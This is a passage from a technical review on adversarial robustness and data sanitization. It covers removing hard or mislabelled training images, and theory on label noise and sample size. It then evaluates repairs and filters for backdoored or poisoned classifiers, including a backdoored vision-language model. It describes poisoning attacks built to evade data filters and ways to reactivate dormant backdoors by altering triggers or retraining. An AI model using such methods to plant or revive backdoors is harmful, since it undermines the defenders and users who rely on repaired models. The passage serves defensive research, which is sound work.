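When Maroto and Frossard removed the hardest pictures, they lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and did not improve accuracy under attack. During the first 100 to 150 of 400 epochs, the models were more robust than those trained after removing the same number of pictures at random. This advantage disappeared and then reversed as training went on and the models saw more new pictures, especially when a larger share had been removed. The gains in the smaller experiments may therefore depend on a shortage of data.

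Maroto and Frossard tested these models only with a Carlini–Wagner attack. If that attack, like PGD, is biased towards models trained on the full set, it could have hidden a benefit from removing examples. Results from Lee and colleagues make this less likely. When they removed the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained with TRADES, accuracy fell under PGD but rose from 56.53% to 57.40% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, as it did under A³.

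PUMA uses DeepFool to estimate each image's distance from the model's decision boundary. It removes the farthest images and keeps the hard ones near the boundary, but weakens the training attacks on them so that they aren't pushed across it. Clean accuracy rose from 87.87% to 91.37%, while accuracy under attack stayed almost the same, at 58.53%. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under attack fell from 14.56% to 13.05% when PUMA removed no images, and to 7.22% when it removed 10%.

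### Whether the gain extends to ordinary training

Liu and colleagues reported their 2018 gain for models with ordinary training. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the gain from removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 shrank as the training budget fell. The table gives the change in accuracy under A³, in percentage points:

| Budget | PGD training | TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | +0.76 | +0.56 |
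| 4/255 | +0.68 | −0.18 |
| 2/255 | −0.34 | −0.60 |

None of these changes alone exceeds the margin of error, but both columns fall steadily. Extending the trend to a budget of zero would suggest that removing hard examples does not make ordinarily trained models more robust, contrary to the 2018 result.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because Lee and colleagues attacked each model at the budget it was trained with. A budget of zero means no attack, so the last entry in each column would be the change in clean accuracy. Removal usually lowers clean accuracy, so the trend could end below zero even if removal moved most pictures farther from the boundary. To test the 2018 claim, a researcher would need to keep the training budget at zero and vary only the attack.

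Other results suggest that hard examples do less harm in ordinary training than in adversarial training. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 pictures. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 77.60% for the model trained on the hardest pictures and 78.46% for the one trained on the easiest. With PGD training at 8/255, clean accuracy was 19.92% for the hardest and 61.63% for the easiest. Under attack, the PGD-trained model that used the hardest pictures scored 8.68%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

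*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-100. Removing unusual training pictures raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's clean accuracy on typical test pictures from 85% to 92%, and its accuracy under attack from 44% to 52%. In ordinary training, the unusual pictures did not reduce performance on typical ones. Because this harm seems largely absent from ordinary models, a gain like the one reported in 2018 would need a different explanation.

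There is little direct evidence on the robustness of ordinary models. According to *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, the gap in robust accuracy between models trained on easy and hard pictures was much smaller with ordinary training than with PGD training. But at the usual budgets, ordinary models classify almost no attacked pictures correctly, so any gap between them has to be small. The 2018 study avoided this problem by also measuring distances, but it used different data, and its strictest font-based filter removed 49% of the MNIST training set, compared with the 20% at which Lee and colleagues' gain peaked on CIFAR-10. The later experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the 2018 gain.

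### Controls for a fair comparison

Removing a random set of the same size as the sanitized set separates the effect of losing data from the effect of which examples are removed. In Maroto and Frossard's experiment, removing the easiest 22% of training images lowered accuracy under attack by 1.17 points, while removing a random 22% lowered it by 0.30. The choice of images therefore accounts for the other 0.87 points. The same table has no matching control for their 12% removal, since the random set is a different size.

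The random set should also match the sanitized set's mix of classes, because much of Lee and colleagues' gain disappeared when they balanced the classes. A second random set that keeps the original mix would show how much the change in mix contributes. Researchers should draw several random sets, because any one may happen to contain unusually useful or harmful pictures.

All the models need the same training schedule and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. If the number of epochs stays fixed, a smaller training set means fewer updates, but the random control has the same reduction. Researchers should use separate validation data to choose checkpoints, the share of examples to remove and other settings. Dong and colleagues reported the highest test accuracy reached during training, which tends to overstate every model's accuracy, especially when that accuracy fluctuates. Also reporting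 the final checkpoint's accuracy would show whether sanitization did more than prevent overfitting.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.54 points between runs. With that much variation, five runs in each group give a margin of about ±0.7 points for the difference in averages, which is enough to detect a gain of 1.5 points. Detecting the 0.12-point gain that Dong and colleagues found with PGD training at 8/255 would take more than 150 runs in each group.

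## What theory predicts when training examples are removed

Mathematical results differ on whether removing training examples makes a model more robust. Removing wrong labels should help a model that would otherwise fit them, and removing hard examples helps in some simplified models of adversarial training. Removing typical examples should reduce robustness. All of these results rest on assumptions that real image classifiers only partly satisfy.

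### Wrong labels that a model fits

Suppose a training picture z shows a 3 but is labelled 8, and the model learns to answer 8 for it. An attacker can then fool the model on any picture of a 3 within the perturbation budget of z by changing that picture into z. Clean accuracy need not fall, because ordinary test pictures almost never coincide with z. A model that is wrong only on the mislabelled training pictures could therefore still be fooled on every test picture near one of them, which would lower its robust accuracy.

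Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove a theorem of this kind for two classes. They assume that k balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains at least c₂/k of it, and that no ball contains both classes. Each training label is wrong with probability r. If the training set has at least

(k / (r × c₂)) × log(k/δ)

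examples, then with probability 1 − δ, every model that fits all the training labels has a robust accuracy of at most 1 − c₁ at a budget of 2ρ.

The theorem holds because every ball probably contains a wrong label in a training set this large, and any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart. Suppose 100 equally likely balls contain all the data and 1% of labels are wrong. With 76,000 training examples, each ball contains 7.6 wrong labels on average, and the chance that at least one ball has none is at most about 5%. If every ball has one, any model that fits the training set has a robust accuracy of 0%.

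Sanyal and colleagues also construct a problem in which a model can fit every wrong label and still have 100% clean accuracy, but no model that fits them all has robust accuracy above 90%. A different type of model, which cannot fit the wrong labels, scores 100% on both measures.

Real data may not fall into balls that each contain one class, and *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops this assumption. Its result applies to any bounded region that contains a share M of the data, where N is the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the region. With at least (8N / (M × r)) × log(2N/δ) training examples, every model that fits all the labels is vulnerable on at least M/4 of the data at a budget of ρ, again with probability 1 − δ. In the example with 100 balls, this takes about 660,000 training examples, and the guarantee is only that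 at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable.

For images, N can be far larger than any real dataset. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering every possible MNIST image at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples. Counting the boxes exactly gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still impossible to collect. Yet experiments show the effect with 50,000 examples.

No better theorem is possible without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where even an exponentially large training set leaves the examples far apart. A model can then fit each wrong label with a tiny region of error around it and remain robust almost everywhere. Neural networks evidently do not confine their errors this tightly when they fit wrong labels. In another construction, all the data lie on a line, and the model's error regions are T-shaped,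 narrow on the line but wide just above it. Ordinary inputs rarely land in the narrow part, but an attacker can push many of them up into the wide part.

### Which wrong labels do harm

Sanyal and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST by randomly relabelling a growing share of the training images. Errors under a PGD attack rose sharply, while errors on clean images grew much more slowly. In a simpler test, they generated noisy copies of one 0 and one 1. Most of the successful adversarial images lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation, as the theory predicts. When the copies varied too little for the network to fit the wrong labels, it stayed robust.

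Other theoretical work links fitting noise to poor robustness. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can greatly increase errors under attack even when the true relationship is robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) shows that models that predict a number cannot achieve the best possible rate of improvement under attack if they fit the training data too closely.

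The harm from wrong labels depends on where they are. Paleka and Sanyal consider data in which half the examples belong to A common groups and half to B rare ones, with B much larger than A. Wrong labels spread evenly make a substantial share of inputs vulnerable. If the same number of wrong labels fall only in the rare groups, a model can fit them all with only about A/B of inputs vulnerable, because each wrong label affects a tiny group.

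Human labelling mistakes seem closer to the second case. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, while the same share of random mistakes reduced robustness more. The pictures that people mislabelled also had higher memorization scores than average, which suggests they were unusual. Correcting or removing ordinary labelling mistakes may therefore improve robustness less than experiments with random labels suggest.

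These theorems cover only models that fit every training label, which adversarially trained models often do not. Sanyal and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 fitted 99.98% of its training images after ordinary training, but 86.03% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. When they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, or about 9,000 images, an adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The network must therefore still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

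### A model of hard examples

Lee and colleagues propose a different reason to remove examples, which applies even when every label is correct. Their mathematical model has two classes and three kinds of input feature:

| Feature | Normal examples | Hard examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | Average η | 0 |
| Fragile | Average βη | Average βη |
| Memorized | 0 | Average η in training, βη on new examples |

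The averages point towards the correct class, β is between 0 and 1, and every nonzero feature has a standard deviation of 1. The budget ε lies between βη and η, so an attack can reverse the average of a fragile feature but not that of a robust one.

Adversarial training gives the fragile features a weight of zero. If the training set has m normal and n hard examples, the robust feature gets a weight of m/√(m² + n²) and the memorized feature gets n/√(m² + n²). The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds a constant bias b, and chooses a class by the sign of the total.

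Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard examples to the training set lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal examples (Theorem 6). On hard examples, adding them raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy (Theorem 7). Removing hard examples should therefore raise robust accuracy on both normal and hard examples.

Both theorems require b to be nonzero, a condition that appears only in the proofs. For a normal example, the model is right when

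(m/√(m² + n²)) × (robust feature) + b

has the correct sign. If b = 0, the positive weight cannot change the sign, so n has no effect. The same is true of hard examples as long as n is above zero. With Φ(z) as the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the four accuracies at b = 0 are Φ(η) and Φ(η − ε) for normal examples, and Φ(βη) and Φ(βη − ε) for hard ones.

These are the accuracies for η = 2, β = 0.25 and ε = 1:

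| Bias | Hard examples per 100 normal | Normal, clean | Normal, attacked | Hard, clean | Hard, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 96.3% | 81.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 96.0% | 80.5% | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 94.9% | 78.6% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| 0 | Any number above 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 30.9% |

More hard examples shrink the weight on the robust feature, so a given nonzero bias b does more damage. But the two classes are mirror images and equally common, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce a bias. Lee and colleagues leave b out when they derive the weights.

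The gain on attacked hard examples is also less useful than it looks. When the training set has few hard examples, the bias outweighs the memorized feature, and the model gives nearly every hard example the same answer. That answer is right half the time, and the attack cannot change it.

The formulas also omit part of the attack. A normal example's memorized feature is 0, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget could change it by ε. If the weights stay the same, this lowers robust accuracy on normal examples at b = 0 to Φ(η − ε − εn/m). In the example, that accuracy would fall from 81.6% to 69.1% as the number of hard examples rose from 10 to 50 per 100 normal ones. Theorem 6's conclusion about robustness would then hold without a bias. But for hard examples, the same correction gives Φ(βη − ε − εm/n), which rises with n, contrary to Theorem 7. Training against this stronger attack would also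 change the weights, so neither formula is conclusive.

Lee and colleagues conclude that adding hard examples improves clean accuracy on both kinds together whenever n³ ≤ βm³. Their derivation uses an approximation that fails when hard examples are rare. In the first row of the table, n³ is far below βm³, but adding a few more hard examples would slightly lower overall clean accuracy.

The assumption that models memorize hard examples has better support. Lee and colleagues adversarially trained one network with the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures and another without them. Robust accuracy on those pictures was up to 100% for the first network and 0% for the second. A network trained without the easy pictures, however, still classified many of them correctly under attack.

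### Examples that a network cannot learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reaches a similar prediction without relying on a bias. It analyzes a small two-layer network that can represent the robust feature of most examples but not that of a few "unlearnable" ones. Adversarial training brings robust accuracy on new learnable examples close to 100% when the training set has no unlearnable examples. Including even a handful of unlearnable examples leaves that accuracy near 50% or lower, no better than guessing between two classes.

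The difference arises late in training. Once the network has learned the robust feature, the learnable examples cause little further change. The unlearnable examples still have a high loss, which the network can reduce only by memorizing their random noise. An attacker can then exploit this by adding similar noise to a new input. The theory favours this result by assuming that the attack used in training never changes the noise, so the network cannot learn to resist changes there.

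The prediction concerns long training, so stopping early could provide much of the same benefit as removing examples. The prediction also depends on the network. Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each architecture and counted the CIFAR-10 training pictures that all 60 got wrong, each at its most robust checkpoint. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Bad labels alone could not explain why larger networks could learn so many of these pictures. The pattern could also explain why Dong, Liu and Shang found in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* that the benefit of removal shrank as networks grew.

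### The cost of having fewer examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows why removing examples can hurt robustness. In its main model, two classes have centres at θ and −θ, and each example is its class centre plus random noise. The centre has d values with a typical size of 1, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of about d^(1/4). A single training example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes up to about ε²√d examples, ignoring constant factors, where ε is the most an adversary can change each value.

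A rough calculation shows where this number comes from. If the model uses the average of n examples as its weights, each weight contains noise of about σ/√n. The correct class leads by about d. An attacker who shifts every value by ε can exploit the noise in all d weights at once, which lowers the lead by about εdσ/√n. The correct class stays ahead only if n is greater than about ε²σ², which here is about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning method can achieve expected robust accuracy much above 50%.

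How much robustness is lost by removing examples depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is either −1 or 1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example can be enough for robust accuracy too. MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST examples it needed. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A sanitization method that discards half of MNIST without harm may therefore reduce robustness when applied to colour photographs.

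In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This seems to conflict with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, but they study a distribution on which ordinary learning needs unusually few examples, whereas Hanneke and Shaeiri require a method to succeed on every possible distribution, including those where ordinary learning already needs many. For linear models with d inputs, succeeding on every distribution takes a number of examples proportional to d, which is more than √d. Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee also does not cover a single adversarially trained network, because their method takes a vote among many robustly trained models, each trained on a random selection of about half the examples.

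Both results assume that the training examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. They therefore apply better to the random control than to a sanitized set, whose examples were selected by a filter.

Extra data can even harm clean performance. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) analyzes adversarially trained linear models and finds that clean loss always falls with more data when the perturbation budget ε is small. When ε exceeds the average size of the useful signal, clean loss eventually rises. With one feature, for example, the average in a small sample may exceed ε by chance, usually with the correct sign, and the model uses the feature. In a large sample, the average is close to its true value, which is below ε, so the model learns to ignore the feature.

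### How well the predictions match the experiments

The sample-size results correctly predict that removing training examples at random lowers robust accuracy, as Dong and colleagues found on three datasets. But the sample-size results do not explain why removing the same number of low-quality pictures did so little harm.

Lee and colleagues proved theorems predicting that removing hard examples raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, as happened in their main CIFAR-10 experiment. They also proved that, for a linear model, an attack widens the gap in difficulty between hard and easy examples, which fits their finding that the gain in robust accuracy shrank at smaller perturbation budgets. But the theorems imply that robust accuracy should keep rising until no hard examples remain, and in the experiment it peaked when about 20% of the pictures had been removed. Lee and colleagues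 suggest that real pictures do not divide cleanly into normal and hard. For a fixed bias, their formulas also depend only on the ratio of hard to normal examples, so the gain should persist in larger datasets, but Maroto and Frossard found no such gain by the end of training when they had added a million generated pictures.

Dong and colleagues found that low-quality pictures are not simply mislabelled, so label noise can explain only a small part of these results. If CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong as often as Northcutt and colleagues estimated for its test labels (0.54%), about 270 of the 50,000 are wrong. Removing the lowest-quality 20% discards 10,000 pictures, so at most 2.7% of the discarded pictures would be mislabelled.

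Wrong labels also probably don't explain most of the gain that Liu and colleagues reported on MNIST in 2018. Their font-based filter should have removed most wrong labels at a threshold of 0.7, because a model trained on printed digits would rarely give a wrong label such a high probability. Yet robustness continued to improve at stricter thresholds, which mainly removed correctly labelled digits.

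## Models cleaned of poisoned data or backdoors

Researchers who filter out poisoned data or repair a backdoored model usually report clean accuracy and the trigger success rate, which is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Many papers call the trigger success rate the attack success rate, a name that other papers use for the success rate of adversarial perturbations.

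The triggered inputs should exclude any that already belong to the chosen class. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a model that ignored the trigger and classified every input correctly would have a trigger success rate of 10%. Evaluators should also report clean accuracy with this rate, because a model that never predicts the chosen class gets the best possible rate, 0%, even if it classifies clean inputs poorly.

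### What the usual pair leaves out

Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate measures resistance to adversarial perturbations, because clean accuracy uses unaltered inputs and attack success rate uses a trigger that the attacker fixed before training. Triggers can also be far larger than the usual perturbation budgets. A patch that turns a black pixel white has an ℓ∞ size of 1, about 32 times 8/255, so an attack limited to 8/255 cannot produce it.

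Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, report all three measures together. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with various triggers, then adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks either on all the data or on what remained after a filter removed suspect pictures. They measured accuracy under attack with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Trigger | Data | Clean accuracy | Trigger success | Accuracy under attack |
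| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch | All | 83.72% | 100.00% | 46.28% |
| Small patch | Filtered | 83.59% | 1.26% | 46.63% |
| Faint overlay | All | 82.81% | 3.37% | 46.22% |
| Faint overlay | Filtered | 82.68% | 2.59% | 47.72% |

With the patch, trigger success fell from 100% to about 1%, while clean accuracy and accuracy under attack barely changed. A developer who checked only those two measures would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

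The filter is almost the reverse of removing hard examples. It trains an ordinary model on all the data, attacks every training picture with a budget of 2/255, and discards the pictures that the attack affects least. A patch trigger affects the model's output so strongly that a small perturbation rarely changes it. For the patch in the table, the filter reduced the poisoned share of the data from 10% to 0.13%. The filter missed pictures with the faint overlay because they were as easy to attack as ordinary ones. But adversarial training still stopped the model from learning that trigger.

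Filtering did not reliably improve resistance to perturbations. Averaged over seven triggers, accuracy under attack rose from 46.65% to 47.15% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 61.71% to 59.97% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. On GTSRB it fell for every trigger, and also when the data contained no poison. The filter had discarded about half of the unpoisoned GTSRB training set, so the loss of data may explain part of the fall. Ten-step PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so small differences are uncertain.

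### Repair along a path between two models

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, repair a finished model instead of filtering its data. They published their code under the name "model-sanitization". Their method, path connection, starts with two backdoored networks that have the same architecture and weights w₁ and w₂. It joins them with a curve,

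w(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ is a third set of weights. Training repeatedly picks a random t, measures the loss of the network w(t) on clean pictures, and adjusts θ to reduce it. Every point on the curve is then a candidate for the repaired model. At t = 0.1, its weights are 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂.

The two CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 85% and 87% and trigger success rates of at least 98%. Zhao and colleagues compared path connection at t = 0.1 with other repairs, using either 2,500 or 50 clean pictures:

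| Method | Clean accuracy, 2,500 pictures | Trigger success, 2,500 pictures | Clean accuracy, 50 pictures | Trigger success, 50 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path connection | 88% | 1.1% | 63% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% | 1.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| Pruning | 88% | 43% | 81% | 82% |
| Training from scratch | 50% | 0.4% | 20% | 2.1% |

With 2,500 pictures, pruning matched path connection on clean accuracy, but the trigger still worked 43% of the time. Training a network from scratch gave the lowest trigger success but a nearly useless model. Fine-tuning looked worse on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. With 250 clean pictures, it matched path connection's 89% clean accuracy, but its trigger success was 63%, compared with 4.3% for path connection.

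None of these figures measures robustness to adversarial perturbations, which Zhao and colleagues studied separately on untampered networks. They connected an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one by a path trained on clean images, then attacked nine networks along it with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Loss on clean images showed no barrier along the path, but loss on attacked images rose to a peak between the two ends, which they call a robustness loss barrier. A similar barrier appeared between two adversarially trained networks, and networks in the middle of that path were less robust than those at either end.

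The height of the attacked loss closely followed how sharply the loss curves around each input. For a small perturbation δ,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, describes the curvature. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, the last term can add as much as ½λε² for a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε. Two networks with the same clean loss can therefore differ in robustness because their loss curves differently around the inputs.

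The barrier is a reason to test repaired networks for robustness, because a point on the path that keeps clean accuracy and disables the trigger could be easier to attack than the network it replaces. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test on repaired networks, so the barrier does not show how robust those networks are. They also found that training the path on adversarially perturbed images could make it robust.

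### Choosing a repair when the trigger is unknown

In an experiment, researchers plant the trigger themselves, so they can check whether a repair disables it. A developer with a suspect model does not know the trigger, or even whether the model has one. IBM's patent on path connection notes that the trigger's success rate then can't be measured. It suggests setting a minimum clean accuracy and choosing the point on the path farthest from the original model that still meets it, using distance along the path as a proxy for removal of the backdoor.

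When the developer has too little clean data to measure even clean accuracy well, IBM proposes that the developer first build paths between models with known triggers and record how clean accuracy and trigger success change along them. The developer then assumes that the new path will behave similarly.

That assumption can fail badly. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, retested path connection on several triggers and compared it with their own repair, TSC. These results are for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned:

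| Trigger | Measure | No repair | Path connection | TSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch | Clean accuracy | 92.64% | 92.17% | 89.19% |
| Small patch | Trigger success | 88.74% | 7.62% | 1.90% |
| Overlay | Clean accuracy | 93.66% | 93.23% | 90.14% |
| Overlay | Trigger success | 99.61% | 99.01% | 10.53% |

Path connection worked on patches but did almost nothing on the overlay, so a developer who had used it only on patches would have expected too much of it. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a point in both cases, so it would not have revealed the failure. Peng and colleagues describe connecting the backdoored model to a lightly fine-tuned copy of itself. This may be harder than connecting two separately trained models, as Zhao and colleagues did for their main results.

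TSC is designed to avoid this weakness by using a more distant endpoint. It copies the model and reorders the units within each layer, which changes the copy's weights but not its outputs, then trains a path between the original and the copy. A second path recovers some of the lost clean accuracy, and the method repeats the process three times. TSC brought trigger success below 15% for every trigger tested, but lowered clean accuracy by about 3.5 points in the table's examples.

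Nearly all these repairs need clean data that resembles the original training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) identifies this as a significant practical limit. With path connection, clean accuracy fell from 88% to 63% when the number of clean images was reduced from 2,500 to 50.

Average clean accuracy can also hide what a repair damages. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure the loss for each class,

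D = max(0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair),

and report the largest loss and the average over the worst fifth of classes. They tested six repairs against three kinds of trigger. To mimic normal practice, they first chose each repaired model by its trigger success and overall clean accuracy, and only then looked at the classes.

One CIFAR-100 repair reduced trigger success to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but its worst class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three runs. Another lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points while the attacker's chosen class lost 52. Part of a typical worst-class loss is noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and picking the worst of 100 classes exaggerates chance differences, but chance is unlikely to explain a loss of 52 points.

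The damage extended beyond the attacker's chosen class. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, trigger and repair, that class was never the most damaged. Checking only that class would therefore miss much of the damage.

### Filters that miss poisoned data

When developers sanitize the data instead of the model, they can count how many planted examples a filter removes. Koh and colleagues show why a good count can mislead. Their five filters remove examples that:

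- lie far from the centre of their class,
- lie far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres,
- have a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
- do not fit the main patterns of variation in the data, or
- lie far from their nearest neighbours.

Koh and colleagues found that these filters stopped every earlier poisoning attack they tried. They then designed new attacks to evade the filters. These attacks damaged the spam filter, as described earlier, and raised the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29% by adding 3% poisoned data.

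All five filters estimate what is normal from data that already includes the poison. Poisoned examples placed close together are one another's nearest neighbours, so each looks ordinary. They can also have a low loss, because a model trained on them learns to fit them. Filters like these work better against accidental errors, which occur independently, than against coordinated attacks.

Koh and colleagues tested only linear classifiers, and their attackers knew the clean training data and the defence. Assuming that attackers know this much is right for a cautious test, as it is for adaptive attacks on robustness. A trusted clean test set would have revealed this damage, because the errors occurred on ordinary emails, but it would not reveal a backdoor that a filter had missed, since a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

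### Dormant backdoors

A repair can stop the original trigger from working without removing what the model learned about it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measure what remains with a backdoor existence coefficient. They find the units in the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger, then compare those units' activity on triggered pictures in three networks: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one that never had the backdoor. For each layer, the coefficient is

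(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean),

where S is the similarity of a network's activity to that of the backdoored network. The final figure is the average over all layers. It is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If the similarity in one layer is 1 for the backdoored network, 0.8 for the repaired one and 0.4 for the clean one, the coefficient for that layer is 0.67.

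The coefficient stayed high for many repaired networks whose trigger success rate was close to zero. It was relatively low for three repairs whose training resembles adversarial training, and notably high for one that resets the network's last layer. Computing it requires the backdoored network, a clean network and pictures with the real trigger, so it is a research tool, and a developer with a suspect model could not use it.

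Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested whether a slightly altered trigger could reactivate the backdoor. They changed the trigger in the same way for all images, by at most 0.05 (about 13/255) under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, this raised average trigger success for four of the repairs from 2–7% to 85–96%.

Those figures look like proof that the backdoors survived, but a shared change of that size is also an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same test on networks that had never had a backdoor:

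| Network and data | Never backdoored | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |

Most of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 would have occurred without any backdoor. Only the excess over the clean network can be evidence of a dormant backdoor. That excess was about 9 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 31 points on Tiny-ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it fell to 3 points when the attacker could only send the network images and see its scores.

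The column for clean networks shows again why trigger success is a poor guide to robustness. A network that had never learned a trigger gave the attacker's chosen answer on 85% of pictures when the attacker could optimize the change to each picture.

### Retraining a repaired model

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) use a retuning test to measure how easily further training brings back a backdoor in a repaired model (*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*). They fine-tune the model for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carry the trigger, and then measure again how often the trigger works.

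Clean networks barely learned the trigger in that time, and the same was true of networks that Min and colleagues had repaired by training on real triggered pictures with correct labels, which requires knowing the trigger. Networks repaired by the usual methods relearned it quickly. For networks repaired by two of the best methods, the trigger's success rate returned to roughly 82% and 85%.

To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks in different proportions. When the repair had used the real trigger, trigger success stayed low until the backdoored network supplied more than 80% of the mixture. With the usual repairs, trigger success rose above 20% when the backdoored network supplied only about half. These repairs had apparently stopped as soon as the trigger failed, leaving the network close to its backdoored state.

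The paper's repair method, PAM, moves the network farther from the backdoored one. It reconstructs an approximate trigger and computes each training update on a mixture of the current and backdoored networks, so training continues after the current network has stopped responding to the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned data, the trigger succeeded against PAM-repaired networks an average of 2.24% of the time before retuning and 4.55% after.

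Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot retrain the deployed model and instead adds perturbations to images containing the trigger. This raised the trigger's success rate on repaired networks by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean ones. The contrast is partly by design, because the first version of the attack also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for perturbations that fooled a network repaired with the real trigger. The test therefore measures what remains of the backdoor rather than ordinary weakness to perturbations.

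A later comparison was less favourable to PAM. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran the retuning test with ten triggers on CIFAR-10, including several designed to blend in with ordinary features. Their repair, BI-BAU, generates altered pictures that imitate the backdoor while keeping their original content, and trains the network to classify them correctly. These are averages over the ten triggers:

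| Repair | Clean accuracy | Trigger success | Trigger success after retuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | Not tested |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Using the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |

PAM and an earlier repair, SAU, looked similar before the retuning test but differed by more than 30 points on it. BI-BAU came close to the repair that used the real trigger, but lost about six points of clean accuracy. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the same version of BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy from 95.17% to 87.11%, and the trigger still succeeded 19.30% of the time after retuning.

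A trigger that imitates reflections is an important exception to the averages, since even the repair that used the real trigger went from 2.6% to 70.8% after retuning. Some triggers may be easy to learn, in which case a fast return does not prove that the backdoor was still there. Running the test on a clean network with the same trigger would show how much of the rise is new learning.

Researchers have started to apply this test to models that handle both text and images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) varies the number of poisoned examples used in retraining from 10 to 500. When LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, had been repaired with older methods, as few as 50 examples restored high trigger success. Trigger success rose much more slowly after repair with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method. Testing several amounts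 gives a curve, which is more informative than a single pass-or-fail result.

### The smallest trigger

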